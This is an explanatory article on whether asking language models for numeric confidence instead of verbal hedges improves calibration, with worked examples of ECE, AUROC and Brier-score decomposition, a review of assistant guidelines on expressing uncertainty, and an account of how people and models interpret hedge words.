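# Asking language models for numeric confidence instead of relying on hedges: effects on calibration

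## What are hedging, stated numeric confidence and calibration?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones, so a person who cannot check an answer needs another way to judge how much to trust it.

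A model can express its confidence in an answer in words or as a number. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt about a claim, such as "probably" or "I believe". Stated numeric confidence is a number that the model writes, on request, as its chance of being right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, call the two "linguistic verbalization" and "numeric verbalization", and much of the research uses similar terms. Numbers appeal to engineers because software can compare them with a threshold. When confidence falls below the threshold, a system can withhold the answer, search for more information, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

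A model generates "70%" by the same process as it generates "probably", and neither gives direct access to what goes on inside the model. Wang and Zhang warn that confidence in either form may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model actually knows.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks what year the first Tour de France took place. The answer is 1903. The table shows four ways a model might give it.

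| What the user adds to the question | A possible answer | Name for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The first Tour de France took place in 1903." | Default hedging (here, none) |
| Nothing | "I think the first Tour de France took place in 1903." | Default hedging |
| "If you are unsure, say so in words." | "It was probably 1903, though I am not certain." | Requested hedging |
| "Give the chance, from 0 to 100%, that your answer is right." | "1903. Confidence: 70%." | Stated numeric confidence |

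Default hedging is the doubt a model expresses when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. The same prompt can produce a flat answer or one with "I think" in it, and often the model expresses no doubt at all. Requested hedging is the doubt a model expresses when the prompt asks it to flag uncertainty. Both kinds can use exactly the same phrases, but the instruction changes how a reader should interpret an answer with no hedge. If the user asked for doubt to be flagged, a flat answer amounts to a claim of confidence. Otherwise, the model may have left the hedge out merely because it seldom writes one.

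Asking a model for a number gives every answer a confidence level, including answers it would otherwise have stated without a hedge. Numbers also allow finer distinctions than most people would hear between "probably" and "I think", but the added precision may not be informative. If a model gives one answer 73% and another 78%, the second is not necessarily more likely to be right.

### Calibration and discrimination

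Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 70% confidence to a set of answers and 70 out of every 100 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Psychologists were testing people in the same way with trivia questions long before language models existed, and most people turn out to be overconfident.

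Calibration is a property of a group of answers rather than a single answer. One wrong answer given with 70% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated model would get about three in ten such answers wrong.

Discrimination is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, however high or low the confidence is overall. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and states 95% confidence in each right answer and 85% in each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but its calibration is very poor because its average stated confidence is 90% and only half its answers are right. A second model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers can't help someone who has time to check only ten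 answers choose which ones to check.

Wang and Zhang require a useful confidence score to have both properties, which are easy to confuse because the word "calibration" can be used for either. The difference matters in practice because one fault is easier to repair than the other. A developer with an answer key could discover that the first model is right when it states 95% and wrong when it states 85%, and could relabel the numbers accordingly. Relabelling cannot fix the model that states 60% for every answer, because its right and wrong answers have the same label.

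Both properties also apply to hedges once someone assigns each phrase a confidence level. Wang and Zhang give the example of mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3. This mapping is itself a source of error that stated numbers avoid.

### Two measures that do not rely on the model's own report

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model about it. Throughout the literature, they use two such measures as alternatives to stated confidence and as checks on it.

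Token probability comes from the model's output scores. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before writing each one the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it writes "1903" as two tokens, "190" and "3", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives 0.72 as the probability of that answer. This figure is available whether or not the model adds "I think" in front. But it is the probability of a piece of text, which can differ from the probability that the text is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "in 1903" and "the year 1903", so each wording looks less likely than the answer they share. Wang and Zhang classify token probability as a "white-box" signal, which requires information from inside the model, and note that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that do not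 expose it.

Sampling agreement estimates a model's confidence from its answers alone. Most assistants generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. If a researcher asks ten times when the first Tour de France was held and the model answers 1903 eight times and 1905 twice, the agreement on 1903 is 80%. With longer replies, the researcher has to decide which ones mean the same thing. A common method is to have a second model judge, for each pair of replies, whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The reasoning is that a model will answer consistently when it knows a fact and vary its answers when it is guessing. However, a model can also repeat a misconception in all ten replies, which gives a wrong answer 100% agreement. Generating ten replies also takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

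### Why assistants use words by default

A chatbot asked the Tour de France question will usually express doubt in words, if it expresses any. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has made this explicit policy in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI instructs the assistant to express uncertainty "naturally, using conversational language", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. It suggests "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the model has no leading guess, and phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" when the model has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. It also suggests phrases such as "If my sources are correct" when the origin of the doubt may matter to the user.

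The passage offers little argument for words over numbers beyond the word "naturally", but the rest of the document suggests a reason. OpenAI has the assistant assume that it is talking with a person unless there are signs that a program will consume its output, and a percentage after every claim would sound odd in conversation. The rule covers only the model's confidence in its own answer. The assistant may round figures about the world or give a range. For example, "100-150 species" is an acceptable reply to a question about Ice Age extinctions, but an unsupported "127 species" is not.

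The rule of thumb is that the assistant should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The case for expressing doubt is stronger when the uncertainty or the stakes are higher. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Under this ranking, hedging a right answer moves the outcome down a place, and hedging a wrong answer moves it up a place. An assistant that hedged everything would therefore miss the best outcome every time it was right. To do well, it has to hedge the answers that are wrong, which is discrimination in the sense above. The ranking does not determine how doubtful the model should be before it hedges, because it orders the outcomes without weighting them. If a confident error did three times as much harm as an unneeded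 hedge, for example, hedging would be the better choice whenever the chance of being right fell below 75%. Other weights would give a different threshold, and a user who sees only "I think" cannot tell which threshold the model used.

Two of the worked examples apply the ranking to MD5 hashes, the 32-character strings that a standard algorithm computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears widely online, and a model may well have memorised it. Giving the correct hash without a hedge is fully compliant, while adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so the recommended reply is to admit uncertainty and point the user to a proper tool. Giving a wrong string after "I believe it's" is a violation, and giving it without a hedge is a worse one.

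OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 December 2025, mainly about teenage users, and another on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither entry mentions the rule on percentages. A much larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a document built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, but OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing the changelog, reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model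 Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

A preference for words over percentages could easily count as style guidance, so that cut may have removed the 2025 rule, and it would be unwise to cite the rule as current. This matters less here because any explicit request for a number overrode the 2025 rule, and a Spec that leaves more of the style to users is unlikely to be stricter.

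These rules are targets that models sometimes miss. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, ran OpenAI's models through 596 short test conversations covering the whole Spec and had another model grade the replies. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%. These scores cover every topic in the Spec, with no separate figure for the rules on uncertainty, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Only direct tests can establish how often models hedge when they are likely to be wrong.

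*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models, lists being "calibrated" as a component of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, to acknowledge doubt or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The same section condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, which rules out at least one kind of hedge. It states no preference between expressing confidence in words and in numbers.

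The Anthropic wording combines two demands, and a model can meet one without the other. It might report its confidence accurately and still be badly calibrated because that confidence is too high. Or its internal estimate might be sound while the phrases it has learned to use overstate or understate it. In the second case, asking for a number might produce better information than the model's usual phrasing, which is why the request is worth testing.

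### The question

Asking a model for numeric confidence can be compared with its default behaviour or with asking it to hedge. The comparison with default behaviour changes two things at once, because the user has both raised the subject of confidence and fixed the form of the reply, and either could cause an improvement in calibration. The comparison with requested hedging changes only the form, so it is the fairer test of whether numbers themselves help. In both comparisons, calibration may improve with or without an improvement in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination may matter more to someone deciding which answers to check.

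## How is a gain in calibration measured?

Studies of model confidence mostly report three metrics: expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the Brier score. A new prompt can improve some of these and worsen others. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When asked to hedge, it says "probably" in every answer, which a researcher converts to 0.70 using a scale that maps phrases to probabilities. When asked for numbers instead, it gives the same answers but states 0.95 for 50 of them, of which 40 are right, and 0.80 for the other 50, of which 20 are right.

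### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. Each bin has an average confidence and an accuracy, and ECE is the average difference between the two, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. The hedged answers are all in one bin, where confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so their ECE is 0.10. The answers with numeric confidence are split evenly between two bins. The model is 0.15 too confident in the upper bin (0.95 against 0.80) and 0.40 too confident in the lower one (0.80 against 0.40). The ECE is therefore 0.275, so by this measure alone, asking for numbers made calibration almost three times worse.

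ECE is a fair test of whether the level of confidence is right, but it doesn't measure discrimination. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a predictor that always gives 0.5 on questions with an average accuracy of 50%. Its ECE was 0.00, the best possible score. They explain that trivial predictions can score this well because ECE is not a *proper scoring rule*.

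### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $c_i$ is the confidence in a right answer, and $c_j$ is the confidence in a wrong one. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

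The example contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With the hedges, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as for random guessing. With the numbers, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 pairs, equal confidence in 1,000 and lower confidence in 200. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71.

The half point matters very much for hedges, because a small set of phrases produces many ties. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has no term for ties. Taken literally, it would give the numbers 0.50 and the hedges 0, which is the score for a perfectly backwards ranking.

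AUROC depends only on how the model's stated confidence ranks its answers, so if the model divided all its stated numbers by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.71.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

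$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, each right answer hedged at 0.70 contributes 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for an average of 0.25. The numeric confidences score 0.291, which is worse. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is lowest when the model states exactly 60%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for that reason.

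A single total cannot show whether a poor score comes from a wrong level or a poor ranking. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates the two, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. Group the answers by stated value, so that group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$. The average squared error in the group is

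$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right is the group's squared calibration error. The second remains even when the stated confidence is exactly right, because some answers in the group are right and others wrong. Averaged over all groups, that second term equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy, minus the spread of the group accuracies around $a$. The score therefore has three parts:

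$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, the average squared calibration error of the groups. Resolution is $\sum_k w_k(a-q_k)^2$, the spread of their accuracies. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$.

Reliability is an error despite its name, so lower is better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which applies the decomposition to language models' reports about themselves, describes ECE as the counterpart of reliability that uses absolute differences instead of squares. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right.

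| Measure | Hedges, all 0.70 | Numbers, 0.95 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.291 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Recalibration replaces each stated value with the accuracy observed at that value. The hedges become 0.60, and the numbers become 0.80 and 0.40. The reliability term falls to zero, leaving uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.24 for the hedges and 0.20 for the numbers. Although the numbers are worse calibrated than the hedges before recalibration, they better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

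A person with time to check 50 answers could use that information immediately. Checking the 50 answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 would find 30 of the 40 errors, whereas checking a random 50 of the identically hedged answers would find about 20. But software that flags answers below 0.75 would flag nothing until someone recalibrated the numbers.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same reversal in real data. It compared three confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 test questions. The first was verbal: the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", each with a preset probability. The second was sampling agreement over ten answers, and the third was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The verbal labels had a ten-bin ECE of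 0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The verbal signal's ECE was low because its confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy. Only 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task, the verbal confidence never exceeded 0.50 after calibration.

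The decomposition is exact only when every answer in a group has the same confidence. When *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied it to stated confidence in ten wide bins, the score computed from the three parts differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. That error is too small to affect the comparison in the table, but large enough to make a comparison between close scores unclear.

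### Choices that create or hide a gain

ECE depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a model states 0.90 confidence for 50 answers that are all correct and 0.80 for 50 answers of which 70% are correct. With ten bins, the groups are in separate bins and each group's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. With five bins, both groups share a bin, their errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

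Models add to the problem by using few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available whole numbers, so most bins are empty or nearly empty and the result depends on two or three bins. The choice of bins can decide a close comparison. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the verbal labels' lead over the probe was 0.013 with 15 bins and 0.001 with ten.

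The handling of refusals can affect the scores more than the choice of bins. Suppose a model asked to hedge refuses 20 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong and still says "probably" in every other answer. If the researcher drops the refusals, 60 of the remaining 80 answers are right, and the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the researcher counts each refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence, AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.75. That is higher than the 0.71 for numeric confidence, even though the model's hedges still don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

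In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared hedges with stated numbers. They dropped refusals from ECE but scored them as zero confidence for AUROC. They argue that refusing is itself a form of discrimination, which is reasonable, but the resulting AUROC does not separate gains from refusing from gains from hedging. Their grading rules also count some vague answers as refusals. If the correct figure is 120,000, "around 100k" counts as no attempt, so a prompt that encourages vagueness can remove answers from the ECE calculation.

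ffrench-Constant and colleagues argue that dropping refusals flatters models that refuse the hardest questions. In their four-option test, they replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Even this treats a refusal as doubt, which it may not be. Most refusals in their study came on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and in most of those cases the model was declining to reproduce copyrighted material.

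Confidence numbers that models give after refusing to answer are hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) found that 14 models told to report 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer complied between 6.9% and 79.6% of the time, depending on the model. Some reported values such as 0.95, plausibly as confidence in the decision to refuse. The study therefore computes calibration only on real answers. This requires also reporting the share of questions each model answered, since non-attempt rates can range from 0.9% to 75.3%, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). Strictly, calibration figures are comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions.

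A confidence request can also change the answers. If a prompt raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, the uncertainty term would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and the Brier score could improve without the model becoming any better at spotting its errors. The direct evidence suggests a confidence request has little effect on accuracy. *Darmok* (2026) tested a crossword-solving system on 463 clues, using one Gemini model and one Claude model. Removing the confidence request changed accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Removing the request for an explanation as well lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for Gemini and 2.1 for Claude, although the Claude result could be chance. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no change in accuracy without the confidence request.

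However, prompts that produce similar accuracy can still produce different answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted models for a guess with its probability and, separately, for a guess alone. The two replies differed on 59.5% of questions, counting any difference in wording. Prompts for worded and numeric confidence often differ in other ways too. Tao and colleagues requested JSON, a structured data format, in the numeric prompt and a plain sentence in the hedging prompt. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the numeric instruction tells the model that it is answering trivia questions, while the instruction for worded categories tells it only to classify its confidence.

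Even with fixed answers, grading errors can look like poor calibration. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Automatic matching against the answer key gave accuracies of 86% and 88%. An audit credited correct answers that the matching had missed and removed one disputed question, which raised the accuracies to 90.9% and 91.9%. If the first model had stated 95% confidence on every question, it would look nine points overconfident before the audit and about four points after it.

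On hard questions, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence will improve its ECE. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and states 0.90 each time. Its ECE is 0.70. If a cautionary prompt makes it state 0.50 each time, the ECE falls to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.65 to 0.25, but AUROC stays at 0.50 and resolution at zero. If the questions were easy and the model got 90 of 100 right, the same prompt would raise its ECE from zero to 0.40.

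A model could achieve a good AUROC just by identifying hard questions, even if it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated a second predictor that used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83.

### Same answers, different verdict

Kim and Kang compared stated numeric confidence with token probability to measure how much the procedure alone can change a result. They did not test hedges, but their experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on a detail that papers sometimes leave out.

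Kim and Kang used five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. One prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and varied only the text in front of the guess when they computed its token probability. This text was the question followed by "Answer:" in the "bare" context, and the full prompt that had produced the guess in the original context. To make long and short answers comparable, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

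The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the original one. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the original. In the bare context, the average absolute difference between the ECEs of stated confidence and token probability was 0.304, and changing the context shifted that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. Under each measure, the score that performed better in one context performed worse in the other in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

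Averaging over the settings hides the change in ECE. Token probability had a mean ECE of 0.309 in the bare context and 0.308 in the original context, because its ECE was lower in the original context in some settings and higher in others. The direction depended largely on accuracy. Token probability was better calibrated in the original context in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of the settings where it got fewer than half right.

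The AUROC of token probability rose in every case, on average from 0.568 with the bare context to 0.757 with the original context, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher using the bare context would usually conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better, while one using the original context would usually conclude that token probability does.

When Kim and Kang built up the original prompt piece by piece, the largest improvement in ranking came from an instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding the request for a probability changed AUROC by only -0.002. The instruction probably helped because a model may answer a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare name or date gets a low probability for reasons of style.

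The shift also appeared with a 0–100 scale and in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. With multiple-choice questions, the ECE shift was large for only one of the five models. Recalibration did not remove the dependence on context, since a correction fitted in one context and applied in the other worsened the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. All the questions were short and in English, and the models answered without reasoning first, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to current commercial systems.

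Kim and Kang turned their results into a reporting checklist. The last column gives a finding from their experiments that bears on each item.

| Choice | What to report | Evidence from Kim and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | The prompt and the settings for generating text | Two prompts gave different answers to 59.5% of questions |
| Answer scored | That token probability and correctness both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the answer key's wording instead moved the ECE gap by 0.054 (bare) or 0.224 (original) |
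| Context for token probability | The full preceding text and where the answer starts | Moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| Combining tokens | The method, such as an average or the first token alone | Moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Correctness | The grading rule and the answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by 0.181 (bare) or 0.005 (original) |
| Measures | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | Mean ECE of token probability stayed at 0.31 while its AUROC rose by 0.19 |
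| ECE method | The estimator and its bins | Other estimators moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average |
| Statistical uncertainty | Paired intervals, naming a winner only where they exclude zero | 13 apparent AUROC flips fell to 8 |
| Answers supplied to the model | Their source and exact wording | Stated confidence differed by 0.114 between two accepted forms of a correct answer |

### A fair test of numbers against hedges

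Most of this checklist also applies to hedges, but the scale that converts phrases into probabilities replaces the rules for token probability. A fair test would start with one set of answers, produced by a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. In separate calls, the researcher would show the model each answer and ask it either to add a hedge if unsure or to give a number. Accuracy would then be identical for both methods. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is a precedent. It collected worded ratings and 0–100 numbers for the same answers, and the numbers came from a separate call after the answer.

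The design is somewhat artificial, because users normally see hedges that the model wrote as part of its answer. A second run should therefore generate separate answers under each prompt, add the model's default hedging as another baseline, and report accuracy and refusals for each condition. The grader should see the answers without their hedges or confidence numbers, so that a confident tone cannot influence the marks.

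*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compares two models by taking the difference between their squared errors on each question that both answered, then averaging these differences. Filling in missing predictions with 0, 0.5 or a model's average would bias the result, each in a different direction. Resampling the questions 10,000 times gives a 95% interval for the average difference. Because both models answer the same questions, variation in difficulty adds less noise. The same calculation can compare one model's hedges with its numeric confidence.

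The researcher should compare numbers with hedges twice, first using confidence as the model expressed it and then after recalibrating both forms. The recalibration should be fitted on a separate set of questions, because a scale with 20 values can overfit a small sample far more than a handful of phrases can. The test should include both easy and hard questions, to show whether a prompt merely lowers confidence on all of them. If numbers score better only before recalibration, their advantage lies in the level of confidence, and a better conversion of hedges to probabilities could have produced the same gain. If they still score better afterwards, asking for numbers has produced information that the hedges did not contain.

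## How can a hedge be scored as a probability?

Calibration error can be computed for a hedge only after someone assigns it a probability, and the result depends on the number chosen. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 "probably" answers were right, the ECE was 0.10 because the researcher had set "probably" at 0.70. For the same text, the ECE would be 0.15 if the word were set at 0.75 and zero if it were set at 0.60. AUROC requires only a ranking of the phrases, but people can disagree about that too, for example about whether "I believe" is stronger than "probably".

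The number assigned to a hedge can be the probability that a typical reader takes from the phrase, in which case the calibration error measures how far the model's wording would mislead people. It can also be the share of the model's answers that are right when it uses the phrase. Using that share recalibrates the hedges, so the researcher should expect a low calibration error on similar questions.

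### How far people differ over the same word

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*). Sherman Kent, who helped run the office behind the estimate, took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. His colleagues gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to a 2018 article that Collins quotes in *Words of estimative probability*. Kent proposed a fixed scale for intelligence officers, on which "almost certain" meant 93%, with a range of 87% to 99% (reproduced in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, 2019). His efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail, according to the CIA's introduction to his 1964 essay.

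The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of how analysts and policy staff interpreted such phrases. The table gives the most common answer for some of the phrases and the share of people whose answers were within 10 points of it.

| Phrase | Most common answer (analysts / policy staff) | Within 10 points (analysts / policy staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90 / 80 | 80% / 81% |
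| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| Better than even chance | 60 / 60 | 78% / 87% |
| Might | 50 / 50 | 66% / 59% |
| Believe | 70 / 70 | 55% / 54% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

"Believe" is especially awkward for research on language models because assistants commonly hedge with "I believe", and almost half of the respondents put the word more than 10 points away from 70%.

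Later surveys found similar problems. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967) reports a survey of 188 people on 41 phrases, in which the probabilities given to opposite phrases did not always sum to 1. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" averaged 0.11. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) found that interpretations varied widely among 881 Dutch speakers, including statisticians. Publishing an official scale doesn't solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues, who tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence community's scale on 924 people, note that readers often ignore such guidelines.

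### Survey tables and language-model judges

The simplest way to score a hedge is to look it up in a table of survey averages. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined four earlier sources into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. If an answer contains several hedges, they average the values, because earlier research found that listeners do roughly the same. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) works in the other direction, using a published meta-analysis of 35 expressions to choose the hedge that fits a given level of confidence.

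A table that assigns a probability to each hedge is easy to use and anyone can check it, but it has no value for unlisted phrases, such as "if memory serves", or for answers without a hedge. Researchers have to choose a value for unhedged answers. When a model seldom hedges by default, that choice can affect the result more than the value of any phrase.

A language model acting as a judge can score any sentence. In a widely used prompt that Tao and colleagues reprint, the judge extracts each claim from an answer and gives it a "decisiveness" score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim seems from the wording alone. In the prompt's worked examples, a claim introduced by "I think" scores 0.8, and a claim that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" and also contains "may be" scores 0.6. According to Tao and colleagues, earlier researchers had validated this judge on only 18 phrases,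 using the University of Illinois survey, whose respondents were mainly undergraduates.

### A small model trained on human ratings

Tao and colleagues wanted to convert freely worded hedges into numbers with very little computation. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 trivia questions with the correct answers. The models stated each answer at four levels of confidence and wrote refusals as a fifth level. Five crowd workers rated each of 10,000 sentences sampled from the resulting 40,000, using a slider from 0 to 100 for how confident the sentence sounded, regardless of whether it was true. The researchers then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the rating from the sentence.

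On 1,622 test sentences, this mapper had a mean squared error of 50.7, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5's mean squared error was 183 (about 14 points) when the prompt simply asked for a confidence score, and 278 (about 17 points) with the decisiveness prompt. The mapper finished in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

However, filtering the ratings removed much of the disagreement that makes hedges hard to score. Tao and colleagues first identified the workers who consistently gave refusals a zero, as instructed. For each of the five confidence levels, they then discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the mean of those reliable workers' ratings, using the standard deviation of the same group. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or 26%. If all the ratings had followed the same bell curve as the reliable workers' ratings,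 about 68% would have been kept. The test set contains only the sentences that still had at least three ratings, 16% of the original 10,000.

Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but the filter can also remove ratings from careful workers who hear "I believe" differently. The surviving ratings of a sentence can't differ by more than two standard deviations. The limits also apply to a confidence level rather than a sentence, so if GPT-5 wrote a sentence as "moderate" and all five workers heard it as weak, the sentence could lose all its ratings even though the workers agreed. In *CAPphrase*, a public dataset from an online quiz, Kucharski (2026) removed only answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, to preserve the spread of phrases that people read in many ways. The quiz had over 5,000 participants, as Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility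 you'll read this*, so it could give a better picture of human disagreement.

The instructions probably narrowed the ratings further, because workers first saw examples that scored an "I believe" sentence at 60 and an "It might have been" sentence at 30. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the average rating is a poor ground truth, since 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". A mapper that returned 50 would match the average of those two readings but be 20 points away from each. The 7-point error is therefore weak evidence of how closely the mapper would match any one reader.

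The comparison with GPT-5 also favours the mapper because it was trained on ratings of the leftover sentences, which came from the same four models as the test sentences and were rated by the same pool of workers. A version trained only on the confidence level each sentence was supposed to express, without human ratings, still had an error of 85, or about 9 points, so much of the mapper's advantage may come from familiarity with this kind of sentence. GPT-5 is also at a disadvantage because the decisiveness prompt tells it to score a refusal at 1.0, whereas the workers had to score it at 0. The test set has only 11 refusals, but if GPT-5 gave them all 100 points and the workers gave them all zero, they would account for 68 of GPT-5's error of 278.

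The test set is also unbalanced, with 988 sentences at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level, where flat answers belong. The mapper is probably still the best available tool for scoring many differently worded hedges. Its errors are likely to matter less for comparing two prompts than for judging whether a model is overconfident by five points.

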